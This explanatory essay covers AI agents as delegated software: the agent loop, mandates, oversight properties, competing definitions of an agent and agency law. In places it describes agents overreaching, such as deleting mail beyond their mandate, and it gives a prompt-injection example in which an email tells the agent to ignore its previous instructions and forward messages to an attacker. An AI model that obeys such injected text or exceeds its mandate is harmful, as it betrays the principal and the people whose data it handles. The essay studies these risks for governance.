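# Delegating agency to software: what counts as an AI agent and how its operators keep it accountable

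## Delegation, agents and the problem of speed

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions through tools such as a mail program, a web browser or a company's accounts system. It relies on an AI model, today usually a large language model, which is a program trained on text that produces text. In law and commerce, an agent has long been someone who acts for someone else. People who run an AI agent delegate to it in a similar sense, by giving it a task, the authority to act on the task and some choice of means. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026), a paper on how engineers write requirements for such systems, defines agentic AI as "software to which humans delegate bounded, graduated autonomy". Other definitions leave delegation out and classify some real systems differently. But any account of how people can keep such software in check,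 and who answers for what it does, has to start with what they delegated to it.

Email is an everyday example. The technology columnist Siegler (2026), in *Blame My AI Agent*, describes letting assistants from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic watch an inbox. Each morning they summarise what came in, and one keeps a running checklist of messages that need a reply. After a few months, Siegler was comfortable letting them decide what deserved attention, but still rejects every reply they draft, wanting to know what goes out under Siegler's name. Google seems to be taking a similar approach. Gangwar (2026), in *Google could soon let Gemini handle your Gmail inbox for you*, reports that a planned Gmail feature would need a person's confirmation before sending any email or marking a task as completed.

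### One job, step by step

Suppose someone gives an agent access to their mailbox and tells it, "Tidy my inbox. Archive what I don't need and tell me what needs an answer."

The instruction goes first to the harness, an ordinary program wrapped around the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what happens next in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and the same pattern applies to mail. The harness combines the instruction with its own standing instructions, a list of the available tools and a description of the surroundings, and sends the resulting text, the prompt, to the model. The model then either writes a closing message to the user or requests a tool call, a single request to an outside program, such as "list all messages older than a month". The harness carries out the call, adds the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The loop runs until the model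 produces a message instead of a tool call, which Bolin notes can take hundreds of calls.

For the inbox, the model might begin with a plan to sort by sender, archive the newsletters, then look for unanswered questions. The first call returns 4,000 messages, half of them from shops, so the model searches for shop addresses. An unread message from a landlord has the subject line "Newsletter: changes to your lease". The instruction doesn't settle whether the person needs it, and the loop continues either way. At the end, the model reports that it archived 3,100 emails and that six need an answer.

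The person directs this process only through the instruction, the settings made beforehand, and the answers to any questions along the way. The software decides everything else, including what "don't need" means, which messages to open and what to leave out of the closing message. In a very long job, when a conversation outgrows what the model can take in at once, Codex replaces it with a condensed version, so the model can keep to a limit the person mentioned once at the start only if the condensed version includes it. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* also uses the loop to distinguish an agent from a chatbot, and gives the example of an agent filing receipts from a business trip. A hotel charge exceeds the nightly cap, the submission fails, and the agent pauses to ask whether it should fetch the company's expense policy before trying again, though it could have guessed instead.

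Bolin also points out that a coding agent's main product is often the changed files, and that its closing message only marks the end of the turn. Likewise, the inbox agent's product is a changed mailbox, and its message is an account of the changes written by the same model that made them.

### Principal, operator, mandate, permission

An agent's principal is the person on whose behalf it acts. Its operator is whoever runs it and can set its permissions, watch it and stop it. At home these are mostly the same person. In a company, the principal may be an employee and the operator the IT department. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026), a theoretical paper, distinguishes revoking an agent's authority from shutting the agent down, two powers that are easy to confuse. An employee who says "stop working on my mail" has revoked the authority, but the process may keep running, with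 a valid login, until somebody in IT shuts it down.

The mandate is the goal, scope, limits and duration that the principal has authorised. Permission is what the technical system lets the agent do, and it is often wider than the mandate. A login that allows archiving may well allow deleting and sending too. If the agent deletes the landlord's letter, it commits what is called overreach, because it has gone beyond its mandate even though its permissions allowed the deletion.

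Operators can bring permissions closer to the mandate. Anthropic's products let users set each kind of action to always allow, ask first or block, so an agent can read a calendar freely but must ask before sending an invitation. But no setting corresponds to "what I don't need". Ferreira describes a step in which the agent turns the mandate into working intentions, rules and weights. For example, "take care of my travel" might become a commitment to watch for trips, a spending cap and a preference for punctuality. Ferreira counts this translation among the first places where delegation can fail, because any mistake the agent makes there carries over into its later behaviour. Archiving the lease letter would be a failure of this kind, since the agent had permission to do it and, on one reading, was following the instruction.

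### Four properties that come apart

An agent is *understandable* if its operator can grasp why it acts and predict what it will do. It is *legible* if it shows what it does and why in a form that a person can read and check in the time available. It is *steerable* if the operator can effectively redirect, limit or stop it while it works. The arrangement around the agent is *accountable* if someone can trace each action to a person or body that must explain it and bear the consequences.

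An agent can have any one of these without the rest.

- Understandable only: an agent has archived shop newsletters, and nothing else, every night for a year. Its operator knows what it will do tonight and why. But it displays nothing as it works, nobody can halt it midway, and it serves a club mailbox for which no member is responsible.
- Legible only: the club's agent lists each move with a one-line reason, slowly enough to read. The reasons follow no pattern from which anyone could guess the next move, and there is still no way to stop it and nobody to answer for it.
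- Steerable only: a stop button works at once, but the screen shows a spinning wheel, the agent's habits are a mystery, and no one has to explain the results.
- Accountable only: a firm's contract makes the office manager answer for everything the agent does, including the cost of lost orders. The manager could neither predict the agent nor stop it, and explaining one deletion takes a specialist a fortnight with the raw logs.

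Policy documents make some of the same distinctions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), produced by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has a companion report on agents. The companion report uses "interruptibility" to cover pausing, redirecting, stopping and reversing an agent's actions, and adds that the agent must be unable to tamper with the controls. It also distinguishes auditability (whether people can reconstruct what the agent did) from legibility (whether they can understand it). Its notion of legibility includes both a readable display and real comprehension, which should be kept apart because, according to research the report cites, the reasoning a model writes out does not always match the reasoning behind its output. A person can read such a display carefully and still misjudge what the agent will do next.

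The four are defined separately, but in practice they depend on one another. For example, the stop button is of little use to someone who cannot tell when to press it.

### Wiener's argument about speed

That last point dates back to at least 1960, when Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*. Wiener had also written *Cybernetics*, a book about control and communication in living things and machines. The 1960 paper disputed the popular view that people can always step in and change a machine's course because nothing comes out of it that people did not put in. As evidence, Wiener (1960) cited the checkers programs of the day, which learned from past games and could beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play.

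Wiener granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build. But a machine can finish its task long before anyone has worked out how it does it. Criticism then comes too late to be useful, just as a car may hit a wall before its driver can react.

Being able to stop the machine does not solve this. Wiener compares the problem to locomotor ataxia, in which a patient's muscles and motor nerves may be sound but the patient cannot stand because the limbs send back no information about their position. People with a working off switch and a machine too fast to follow are in the same state, because "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". The inbox owner can close the laptop at any time but has no reason to until the lease letter goes missing.

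The conclusion is that if people start a machine whose action is "so fast and irrevocable" that they lack the information to step in before it finishes, they had better be quite sure they have given it the purpose they actually want and not "a colorful imitation of it".

Wiener's argument assumes that the machine finishes acting before anyone can correct it, and that the purpose people give it differs from what they want. He illustrates the second premise with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and gets it as consolation money for his son's death in a factory. Harm requires both conditions, because somebody can stop a slow machine that has the wrong purpose, and a fast machine with the right purpose only does what people want sooner.

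"Machine speed" is best taken to mean that harm can be complete before a person has noticed, decided and intervened. It has little to do with how quickly the processor runs. Another of Wiener's examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, which bankrupts its owner with unsalable stock before the owner learns that production should have stopped six months earlier. By this definition, even an agent that deletes one email an hour works at machine speed if its owner checks on it only once a year.

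Operators can do a good deal about the problem of speed. An agent's speed is a problem only when its actions are also irrevocable, and that depends partly on its permissions. Operators can have the agent archive messages instead of deleting them, hold outgoing mail, or pause after each batch of fifty. Once an email has gone out, slowing the agent down no longer helps. These restrictions have drawbacks, as do approval prompts, logs and stop controls. Siegler finds reviewing drafts tedious, Anthropic observes that an agent which stops at every possible question gives up most of the autonomy that makes it useful, and the Singapore Consensus holds that people cannot approve each action as chains of action lengthen. In a law review article, Kolt (2026) doubts more broadly that monitoring and enforcement will work on agents of such speed and scale.

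The purpose gap is harder to deal with. Operators can narrow it by writing fuller mandates, asking to see a plan first and using agents that ask when in doubt, but they cannot close it. Wiener's argument about slavery helps explain why. He thought slavery was self-contradictory as well as cruel, because the master wants a slave who is both intelligent and subservient, and nobody can be completely both. Delegation has a milder version of this problem. The principal benefits from leaving the choice of means to the agent, and writing an instruction detailed enough to rule out every misreading would take most of the work of tidying the inbox. Anthropic calls getting agents to pursue the right goals one of the harder unsolved problems in agent development. Nobody can therefore fully follow Wiener's advice to be quite sure that the purpose given to a machine is the one intended, and operators have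 more to gain from keeping actions slow enough, or reversible enough, to correct.

### Software compared with a colleague

In *Accountable partial understanding*, a paper on software security, Dykstra (2026) argues that delegating to software differs from delegating to people because people delegate to one another inside institutions that took centuries to build, and software arrives without them. A human assistant who is given a manager's inbox can also misread instructions, and Dykstra grants that "no one inspects a coworker's neurons".

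Responsibility is the clearest case. The manager can question, discipline or sue an assistant who throws away the lease letter. No one is responsible for an agent's decision unless somebody has designed the arrangement to make someone responsible. Siegler ends by jokingly telling neglected correspondents to blame the AI agent. The joke works because blaming the agent changes nothing, and only Siegler can answer for the silence.

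Pace matters too, since meetings, sign-offs and audits developed to handle the amount of work people produce, and agents produce more than they can handle. Agents may also be easier for outsiders to manipulate. A stranger has to deceive a human assistant to turn them, and organisations train their staff against that, but getting text in front of an agent may be enough to steer it. Anthropic gives the example of an email that tells the agent to ignore its previous instructions and forward the last ten messages to an attacker, a trick known as prompt injection. An inbox agent is exposed to this because its job is to read mail, including mail from strangers. The remaining difference Dykstra describes is that people show doubt. They hedge or say "I don't know", and colleagues learn to read the signs, whereas current models write with much the same fluency whether or not they have good grounds.

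These are arguments rather than measurements, and some are firmer than others. The point about responsibility will hold as long as the law gives software no duties, but the point about doubt describes today's models and could become outdated. Anthropic reports that its Claude models check in with the user about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones. This looks like a signal of doubt, though it doesn't show that they stop at the right moments. Dykstra also concedes that human delegation has long had its own failures, including insider threats and groupthink.

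Since no one will ever fully understand these systems, Dykstra asks operators to make their partial understanding accountable, and sets six necessary conditions:

- they state the scope of what they understand and the assumptions behind it;
- they can inspect the evidence independently of the agent;
- a named person or role is responsible;
- they record what remains unknown;
- the people concerned can act on the information;
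- someone keeps all of this current as the system changes.

The agent's closing message about 3,100 archived emails fails the evidence condition because it is the agent's own report of its work. A list from the mail server would pass. Dykstra adds that people must set the bounds of the delegation in advance rather than leave them to the agent at run time, and acknowledges that meeting all six conditions does not guarantee security.

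### What different kinds of evidence can contribute

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether operators manage any of this in practice, but each covers only part of the question. Conceptual and legal arguments can settle what the terms mean and who owes which duties to whom, but not how often things go wrong. Engineering documents such as Bolin's show how a product works and which controls it has, but not whether people use those controls well. Experiments on supervisors can isolate how a warning or an approval prompt affects someone's judgement, though participants usually have little at stake. Experiments on agents show what they do when they have more permission than they need, but in environments that the experimenters built.

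Usage data show how much freedom operators actually give agents and how often they interrupt them, but mostly not why. Users' own accounts supply reasons, as Siegler's does about drafts, and studies such as *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classify delegation failures from the user's perspective. Such accounts cannot give a failure rate for users at large. Incidents prove that a harm can happen and often reveal which control failed, but they cannot give a rate either, because people rarely report tasks that an agent completed without trouble.

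## Competing definitions of an agent, tested on cases

AI researchers have never agreed on what an agent is. In 1995 Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings, two specialists in systems of cooperating programs, warned that "agent" might become a "noise term". Bent (2025) argues in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* that it more or less has. The definition matters because it determines what a law, contract or study about AI agents covers. Some definitions refer to a person who put the software to work, while others describe only the software.

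### Four families of definition

The broadest definition comes from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook *Artificial Intelligence*, where an agent is anything that can be viewed as "perceiving its environment through sensors and ...". *Agents without Agency* (Timaite and Castelle, 2025) quotes it alongside five other definitions from the 1990s. Robots and chess programs both fit. Such a broad definition suits a textbook that needs one framework for a whole field, but it excludes almost nothing that has an input and an output.

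Other researchers of the time also required an agent to have a lasting purpose. Pattie Maes, writing about software agents in 1993, said an agent "tries to fulfill a set of goals in a complex dynamic environment". Stan Franklin and Art Graesser (1997) required a system that senses its environment and acts on it "over time, in pursuit of its own agenda", so that its actions affect what it senses later. A pocket calculator fails this test because its answer has no effect on the next sum someone types in. The word "own" is harder to apply to an inbox assistant, which has an agenda that a person gave it. Timaite and Castelle show that researchers of the 1990s disagreed about whether the source of an agenda matters. Russell and Norvig did not mind where a system's goals came from, while the roboticist Tim Smithers reserved "autonomous" for behaviour that originates in the system itself.

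Since companies began connecting language models to other programs, many definitions have focused on the model and its tools. Bent quotes two of them. Anthropic (2024) defines agents as systems where language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". LangChain, which makes software for building agents, says an agent uses a language model "to decide the control flow of an application". In both, the model rather than the programmer picks the next step. Such definitions are convenient for people who measure how agents are used, because they can count tool calls in a log but can't count agendas.

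Under the delegation definition, whether software is an agent depends on whom it acts for and on what authority. Ferreira gives a precise version of this definition for software, but treats delegation as one form agency can take, not as a requirement for being an agent.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, compared existing definitions in *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026). It mapped the features they mention to the seven elements of its own definition of an AI system. According to *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, in the marketing trade publication PPC Land, all 18 sources reviewed mention objectives and outputs, most mention autonomy, and many but not all mention adaptiveness and influence on the environment. Only 4 mention data or inputs. None of the seven elements concerns the person a system acts for, so these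 counts cannot show how many definitions mention that person.

The OECD also proposes distinguishing "AI agents" from "agentic AI". According to its post *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, agentic AI generally refers to several coordinated agents that split up a task and work on it for long periods with little supervision. Few people distinguish between the two terms in this way.

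### What a mandate contains

In Ferreira's theory, a mandate is a record, and besides the goal, scope, limits and duration it sets how much risk the principal will tolerate. To count as a mandate at all, the record has to meet three conditions:

- the principal created it by an act of authorisation;
- what the agent does on the principal's behalf originates from it;
- the principal can revoke it.

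The condition about origin rules out ordinary app settings. Someone who tells a news app to send fewer alerts is adjusting a service whose goals the designer chose, not giving it a task. The same choice could be part of a mandate if the person had asked an assistant to keep them informed and recorded "no more than two alerts a day" as one of its limits.

In Ferreira's definition, authority is delegated only if it can be revoked. An agent with no mandate J in force (J = ∅) is *autonomous*, and any other agent is *delegated*, regardless of who came up with its goals. If a person gives an agent its goals but keeps no authority over how it pursues them, the agent becomes autonomous, because nobody can call it back to its task. A self-driving car is delegated as long as its owner sets the destination and can override the trip.

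The mandate also provides a yardstick for the agent's work, which Ferreira calls agency loss:

L = V(best) − V(done)

Here "done" is what the agent did, "best" is the best thing it could have done within its authority, and V is the value of each by the mandate's standard, judged on what an evaluator can establish, not only on what the agent knew. Suppose an inbox agent may archive and flag messages but not delete them. If it archives a letter from the landlord that it should have flagged, the loss is the difference in value between the two actions. If it deletes the letter, the formula does not apply, because Ferreira scores acts outside the agent's authority separately, as violations. An unauthorised act that happens to turn out well therefore never counts in the agent's favour. Doing too much is also a loss. Among behaviours that would satisfy the mandate, the preferred one under the theory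 changes least, uses the fewest resources and leaves least behind.

Ferreira counts text as an instruction only if it comes from an authenticated source with authority over the agent, tells the agent to act, and calls for action now. An email demanding an urgent transfer fails the first condition, so the agent should treat it as evidence, in this case of a likely scam. Even a genuine instruction cannot extend the agent's mandate unless the principal issues it as an amendment.

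### Why a thermostat can have a mandate

Ferreira's smallest example is a thermostat. A person gives it a task by turning the dial to 20 degrees, and can change or clear that setting at will. The setting therefore passes the test for a mandate, though only a minimal and partial one.

Ferreira classes the thermostat as a *delegated system* and not a delegated agent. Ferreira requires an agent to have five elements: a standing intention, perception of the situation, appraisal of what matters in it, selection among permitted behaviours, and feedback that leads to revision. Missing one is enough to rule a system out, and the thermostat lacks appraisal. To appraise a situation, a system has to use something beyond the current input, such as memory or the expected consequences of acting, and weigh how much the situation matters instead of testing a fixed rule. The thermostat only compares a reading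 of 19 with a setting of 20 and switches on. Its feedback is also incomplete, because it senses the effect of its switching but doesn't change its later behaviour in response.

A person's actions determine whether there is a mandate, which is a separate question from whether the software organises its behaviour in a way that makes it an agent. If these were the same question, either every device with a dial would be an agent, or a simple device would have no principal. Someone who sets the thermostat to 2 degrees before a winter holiday and comes home to burst pipes can hardly avoid responsibility by arguing that a thermostat is not an agent. Similarly, a program does not gain a principal just because it is very sophisticated.

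### Seven cases

The table applies the four families of definitions to seven cases. The script emails a sales report every Monday, the chatbot has neither memory nor tools, and the malware is a worm that keeps spreading after its author has lost any means of recalling it. The last column uses Ferreira's placements for the thermostat, script, chatbot and coding agent, and applies the same tests to the three new cases.

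| Case | Perceives and acts | Pursues an agenda over time | Model that directs tools | Acts under delegated authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes, if a setpoint is an agenda | No | Mandate, but not an agent |
| Scheduled script | Barely: it reads a clock and a database | No | No | Mandate, but not an agent |
| Trading algorithm | Yes | Yes | Only if a language model picks the trades | Mandate; an agent only if it weighs situations |
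| Chatbot | Yes, if text is an environment | No | No | Partial mandate, but not an agent |
| Coding agent | Yes | Yes, for the length of the task | Yes | Mandate, and an agent |
| Agent that hires sub-agents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mandate, and an agent; each sub-agent has a narrower mandate |
| Runaway malware | Yes | Yes | Usually not | No mandate; an agent only if it meets the minimum |

The coding agent and the agent that hires others count as agents in every column. In the other rows, the families of definitions give different results, and these differences have different consequences for who is accountable.

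A rule written for models with tools doesn't cover the **thermostat** or the **script**. That seems right for most purposes, but the script could still send confidential figures to the wrong mailing list every Monday for a year. The perceive-and-act definition counts the thermostat, and possibly the script, as an agent, but it doesn't identify who is responsible for either. Under the delegation definition, neither is an agent, but the manager who scheduled the report is still the script's principal and has to explain the report.

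The **trading algorithm** is a harder case for the tool definition. A program with no language model can still place orders far faster than its owners can follow, which is the problem of speed that worried Wiener. Whether it is an agent in Ferreira's sense depends on its design. A program that buys whenever a price crosses a line reacts as simply as a thermostat and would not qualify, but one that weighs its holdings and the likely effect of its own orders might. In both cases the firm that set the program to work is its principal, so we can tell who answers for it without inspecting the program.

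Ferreira classifies early **chatbots**, which replied to each message and kept nothing, as delegated systems. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations and weighs what a tool call would cause before making it is a minimal delegated agent, although only one of its scores differs from the chatbot's. Classifications this close to the boundary may not be reliable, and Ferreira suggests marking them as critical. The tools are the important change for accountability, because someone who reads a chatbot's bad advice still decides whether to follow it, whereas an assistant with tools may already have acted in that person's name.

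All four families count the **agent that hires sub-agents** as an agent, but only the delegation definition connects it to the agents it hires. Ferreira treats delegation as a graph in which each link carries goals, context, authority and accountability from one party to the next. A hired agent may do only what the agent that hired it has granted. Where several parties set hard limits, an agent may do only what all of them allow. An agent with access to three folders therefore cannot give a sub-agent access to a fourth, and an investigator can in principle follow the links back from a mistake to a person. In practice, agents may condense the context or misread the permissions at each hand-over, which Ferreira lists among the sources of agency loss.

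The **malware** is the hardest case for the delegation definition. The worm perceives, acts and pursues an agenda on thousands of computers, but it has no mandate because nobody retains authority over it. When an agent has no mandate, Ferreira holds its current owner responsible, who keeps it running and can shut it down. A worm either has no such owner or, absurdly, belongs to the victims whose computers keep it running. Its author plainly ought to be held responsible but is no longer its principal. Releasing a worm breaks Ferreira's requirement that every agent have an identifiable owner with an effective power to shut it down, but that doesn't settle who is responsible afterward.

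### Autonomy as a matter of degree

Two coding tools can both count as agents but leave their users with very different amounts to do. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng et al., 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to act without its user's involvement, and names five levels after the user's remaining role. It illustrates the levels with one request, for research on the use of generative AI in the United States, and keeps the agent's model and tools the same throughout.

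1. **Operator.** The user plans and does the work. The agent suggests search queries or completes code, and carries out nothing the user has not asked for or approved. ("Operator" here means the user at the controls, not the person or department that runs the agent.)
2. **Collaborator.** The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the tasks. When the agent runs into a paywall it tells the user, who decides whether to get the article or skip it. The user can take over the agent's part at any time.
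3. **Consultant.** The agent plans and works over long stretches and asks for preferences or expertise. The user can pause it and request changes, but may have no way to take over directly.
4. **Approver.**
5. **Observer.**

Feng and colleagues argue that a developer can choose an agent's level of autonomy, whatever the agent is capable of. They separate autonomy from agency, by which they mean the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. Agency depends partly on the tools available. A program that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs unsupervised all day. An agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has more agency and less autonomy.

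The claim holds best for lowering autonomy, because a developer can always make a capable agent stop and ask, without any new research. Raising a weak agent's autonomy is harder, and Feng and colleagues themselves limit this to simple, well-defined tasks. At the middle levels, a user acting as a consultant is useful only if the agent knows when to consult them, which Feng and colleagues list as an open question. So the developer chooses who is supposed to decide, but how well this works depends on what the agent can do.

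Feng and colleagues allow the "user" to be another AI agent, if that agent issued the request. A sub-agent could then operate at the approver level with software as the approver, and the label would suggest human oversight where there was none. The "autonomy certificates" that Feng and colleagues propose, which an outside body would issue to describe how an agent behaves, would therefore have to state whether the user is a person.

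The OECD paper, as PPC Land summarises it, has a simpler scale with four levels of action autonomy. At the lowest level, the system only recommends, and a person decides whether to act. At the second, it proposes an action and proceeds if a person approves. At the third, it acts unless a person stops it, and at the highest, it acts with no human involvement. The step from needing approval to needing a veto is the important one for accountability, because if the supervisor does nothing, the action now goes ahead instead of being blocked. Even an attentive supervisor may be too slow to veto actions taken at machine speed.

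These schemes also use the same words to mean different things. Feng and colleagues could call a self-driving taxi highly autonomous because its passenger does nothing, while Ferreira would not call it autonomous at all because someone holds a mandate over it. "Agency" in the OECD paper means forming goals independently, reasoning over the long term and adapting strategy, which is much more than Feng and colleagues require. When a company describes its product as an autonomous agent, a buyer cannot tell from the phrase whether anyone is in charge of it.

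### Has the word lost its use?

Bent begins the case for redefinition with two papers presented at the same AI conference. In one, the "agents" were language models linked in a hierarchy to make medical decisions, while in the other they were programs trained by trial and error to play games such as hide-and-seek. If both are agents, a benchmark for agents may measure something that one of them lacks, which makes results hard to compare. Bent worries that the confusion then spreads to journalists and, from there, to policy.

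Under Bent's proposed remedy, a system is an agent only if it has a measurable and lasting effect on its environment, pursues goals through several planned steps, and keeps track of the state of its surroundings from one interaction to the next. Bent then rates systems that meet these conditions as basic, intermediate or advanced on five dimensions: interaction with the environment, complexity of goals, coherence over time, learning, and autonomy. A robot vacuum cleaner scores lowest on learning. It gets an intermediate rating for coherence, because it stores maps and its cleaning history, and for autonomy, because it returns to its charger by itself.

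Bent answers several objections. Some researchers fear that a stricter definition would shut out promising work, but Bent replies that the current broad definition already hinders science more than it helps. If others think five dimensions are too few, Bent says, they can add more. And because nobody can impose vocabulary on a scattered field, Bent offers the framework as a tool that people can adopt where they find it useful.

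These are sensible replies, and a researcher comparing two systems would learn more from such a profile than from the word "agent". But the threshold needs some repair, because Bent excludes old-fashioned expert systems partly for not learning, and learning is not one of the three requirements. More importantly, none of the requirements or dimensions concerns a principal, so two identical vacuum cleaners, one in a private flat and one in a hotel lobby where guests trip over it, would receive the same profile. Bent acknowledges that responsibility for highly agentic systems remains an open question. The dilution of the word is a good reason to say which definition one is using, but not an argument against the delegation definition in particular.

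### Agency as a relation

Timaite and Castelle raise a deeper objection, that agency is not a property a model has in any amount. Drawing on linguistic anthropology, they divide agency into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility covers controlling one's behaviour, composing it to achieve something, and anticipating how others will react. Accountability covers being open to praise and blame, having a right to act, and having a duty to act. They check six definitions from the 1990s against this list and find that all six include control and composition. Only one, by the multi-agent researcher Cristiano Castelfranchi, includes any part of accountability, through the expectation that an agent will return a favour.

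On this view, something is an agent when other people treat it as one and hold it to account, which can vary with the observer and the setting. It is then a mistake to call models "increasingly agentic", because agency is a relation between people and a machine and does not grow with the machine's abilities. Timaite and Castelle also suspect that companies want the public to accept their products as agents so that they can blame the products when something goes wrong. They call the worst version of this "agency washing", in which companies use legal personhood for AI to escape liability. They favour licensing instead, and point to California, which has both granted and withdrawn permission for self-driving cars to operate.

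The historical part of their argument is strong, because most of the classic definitions leave out accountability and so cannot help much in assigning it. The claim that agency is only what people ascribe is harder to accept. An IT department has to decide which programs need a stop button, and it cannot wait to see how colleagues come to regard them. The number of tools a program can call and whether it can delete files affect how dangerous it is, whatever anyone thinks of it.

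The delegation definition incorporates part of the critique, since a mandate is a relation between a principal and a piece of software, not a feature of the software. Timaite and Castelle similarly observe that the economists' idea of principal and agent is relational, but narrower than theirs because it presumes that someone has delegated something. This narrowness is a drawback in the case of the worm. People who hold the worm to account will look for its author, and they can do so under the relational view whether or not the author can still recall it.

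### Who writes the definition

*Lost in Definition*, a brief on agents in defence from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that industry is setting the initial definition of an agent. It compares how leading firms describe agents on seven features: autonomy, reliance on a language model, learning, memory, planning, collaboration and perception. Autonomy is the only feature on which all the firms agree, but they understand it differently. IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots, whereas the consultancy McKinsey says that anyone who has used a customer service chatbot already knows "a rudimentary version of AI agents".

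A loose definition lets a vendor call basic automation an agent and charge more for it, or call a powerful system an assistant and avoid scrutiny. A ministry that orders "agentic capabilities" without further detail may end up with either. CSIS wants buyers to record where a system sits in the workflow, what it may start without approval, whether it works in a team with people or other agents, who is responsible when it acts, how earlier design decisions shape its output, and which human routines it disrupts.

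*Mind the Gap* (Jego, 2026) examined eleven regulatory instruments and industry frameworks, including the EU AI Act, and the designs of six leading developers. The legal definitions consistently confused what a model can do with how developers build an agent around it. They also treated autonomy as a single quantity and described text prediction as if it were deliberation. A regulator who confuses a model's capability with an agent's design might impose duties on a powerful model that only answers questions, and overlook a less capable one with access to a payment system.

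The delegation definition is partly protected against this kind of relabelling, because calling a product an assistant does not change who authorised it or who can withdraw that authority. CSIS's questions about delegated authority and responsibility cover much the same facts. But a seller can still influence the answers, because it usually drafts the contract.

### What the delegation definition captures and misses

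The main advantage of the delegation definition is that it makes overreach meaningful. Software that merely perceives and acts has no authority to exceed. Once a person has granted a mandate, an observer can compare what the agent did with what it was supposed to do, whether the agent is a scheduled script or a team of coding agents. The same comparison will work in 2035 even if agents no longer run on language models, because they will still act for principals.

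However, the definition tends to leave out developers. In Ferreira's account, a mandate makes the principal answerable for the agent's behaviour for as long as it is in force. Suppose a small business buys an accounting agent and a flaw in the model leads it to pay the same invoice twice. The business is the principal, but it did not build the model and could not have found the flaw. A vendor that wanted to avoid blame could point to the customer's mandate without having to claim that the software is a person. CSIS's question about responsibility is better here because it names developers, operators, commanders and institutions as possible answers.

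A mandate also leaves out people other than the principal. An agent that reads a mailbox reads messages from people who authorised nothing, and Ferreira concedes that a principal cannot consent on behalf of colleagues, relatives or bystanders. Because a mandate shows only what the principal wanted, the agent's duties to everyone else have to come from law or from limits that other parties impose.

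In practice, few people write mandates of the kind the theory describes. "Tidy my inbox" has a goal and a rough scope, but no duration or stated risk tolerance. After something goes wrong, the principal and the vendor can each fill in the missing terms to suit themselves. They cannot use the formula for agency loss to settle the dispute, because the mandate's values are an input to it.

Finally, revocability can mean that a principal has the right to withdraw authority, or that the principal can withdraw it in practice. If the right is enough, the worm would still have a principal, because the worm's author can revoke its mandate at any moment by saying so. If revocation has to take effect, an agent that finishes its work before anyone can reach it is hardly under a mandate while it runs, even if its principal authorized it that morning. It is sensible to blame people according to the authority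 they granted, even if they granted it to something they could not call back, but revocation helps them control an agent only if it takes effect. A definition can require effective revocation, but whether a given agent can be stopped in time depends on its permissions, its stop controls and the people watching it.

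## What agency law and economics say about delegation to software

Stopping an agent in time is partly an engineering problem, but law and economics address who has to try and who pays when nobody does. Both fields developed theories of delegation for human agents. The common law of agency covers when one person's acts bind another and what the two owe each other. Principal–agent theory in economics covers the losses that arise when the person doing the work has different aims from the person who asked for it, or knows more.

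### Why software is not a legal agent

American lawyers usually start from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the common law published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Courts often follow it, though it isn't a statute. It defines agency as a fiduciary relationship, which means that the agent has to put the principal's interests first. The relationship arises when the principal "manifests assent" that the agent will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents.

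Software can meet much of this. Someone who types "buy me a record player" has shown assent, and the program that then shops for one acts on their behalf in the ordinary sense of the phrase. Control is a matter of degree. Under the Restatement, a principal must be able to assess the agent's performance, give it instructions and end the arrangement throughout the relationship. A user with a readable log and a stop button can do that if the agent acts slowly enough. Control doesn't have to be perfect even over people, because "no agent is an automaton who mindlessly but perfectly executes commands".

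Software cannot give the consent that agency requires. A model may answer "Happy to help", but it takes on no enforceable obligation. Desai and Riedl (2026), a law professor and a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, therefore conclude in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* that agency law cannot explain the relationship between a person and a program. Both parties must also be legal persons, meaning human beings, organisations with legal capacity, or governments. According to a comment in the Restatement, a computer program can be neither principal nor agent, and programs are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

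Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, notes that the comment is hedged with "at present" and cites only one article in support. Some scholars have suggested treating agency as a spectrum, so that the case for applying agency law grows with the software's autonomy. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman, whom Kolt quotes, raises a good objection. A principal is generally not liable for what an agent does beyond its authority, so calling the software an agent could release its user from liability precisely when the software did something nobody had asked for.

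In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told a customer about a discount that the airline did not offer. The airline argued before a tribunal in British Columbia that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. The tribunal rejected the argument in 2024. Desai and Riedl mention a company head who used AI tools for customer service and, without a tribunal ruling, honoured the wrong prices the tools had quoted.

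People can still delegate to software and set it a mandate, but they can't create a legal agency relationship by doing so. *AI agent agency* distinguishes the two by capitalising Agent, Principal and Third Party when the terms refer to the legal categories.

### One purchase, with a human agent and with software

In an example from Desai and Riedl, a woman called Marla asks an AI agent to buy the best phonograph under $500. The agent searches several shops, recommends a $399 phonograph and places the order once she agrees. Suppose first that a human assistant does this job and Marla leaves the final choice to the assistant.

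The assistant's *actual authority* is what the assistant reasonably believes Marla wants, given what she has said and done. It includes buying a phonograph for $399, and also things she never mentioned, such as paying for delivery, because an instruction always leaves some details open. Desai and Riedl illustrate this with an assistant who is told only that an urgent document must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant picks a $150 courier over services costing $100 and $75. That choice is probably within the assistant's actual authority, since a reasonable person could have read the instruction that way. Buying a $620 phonograph would not be, because Marla set a limit.

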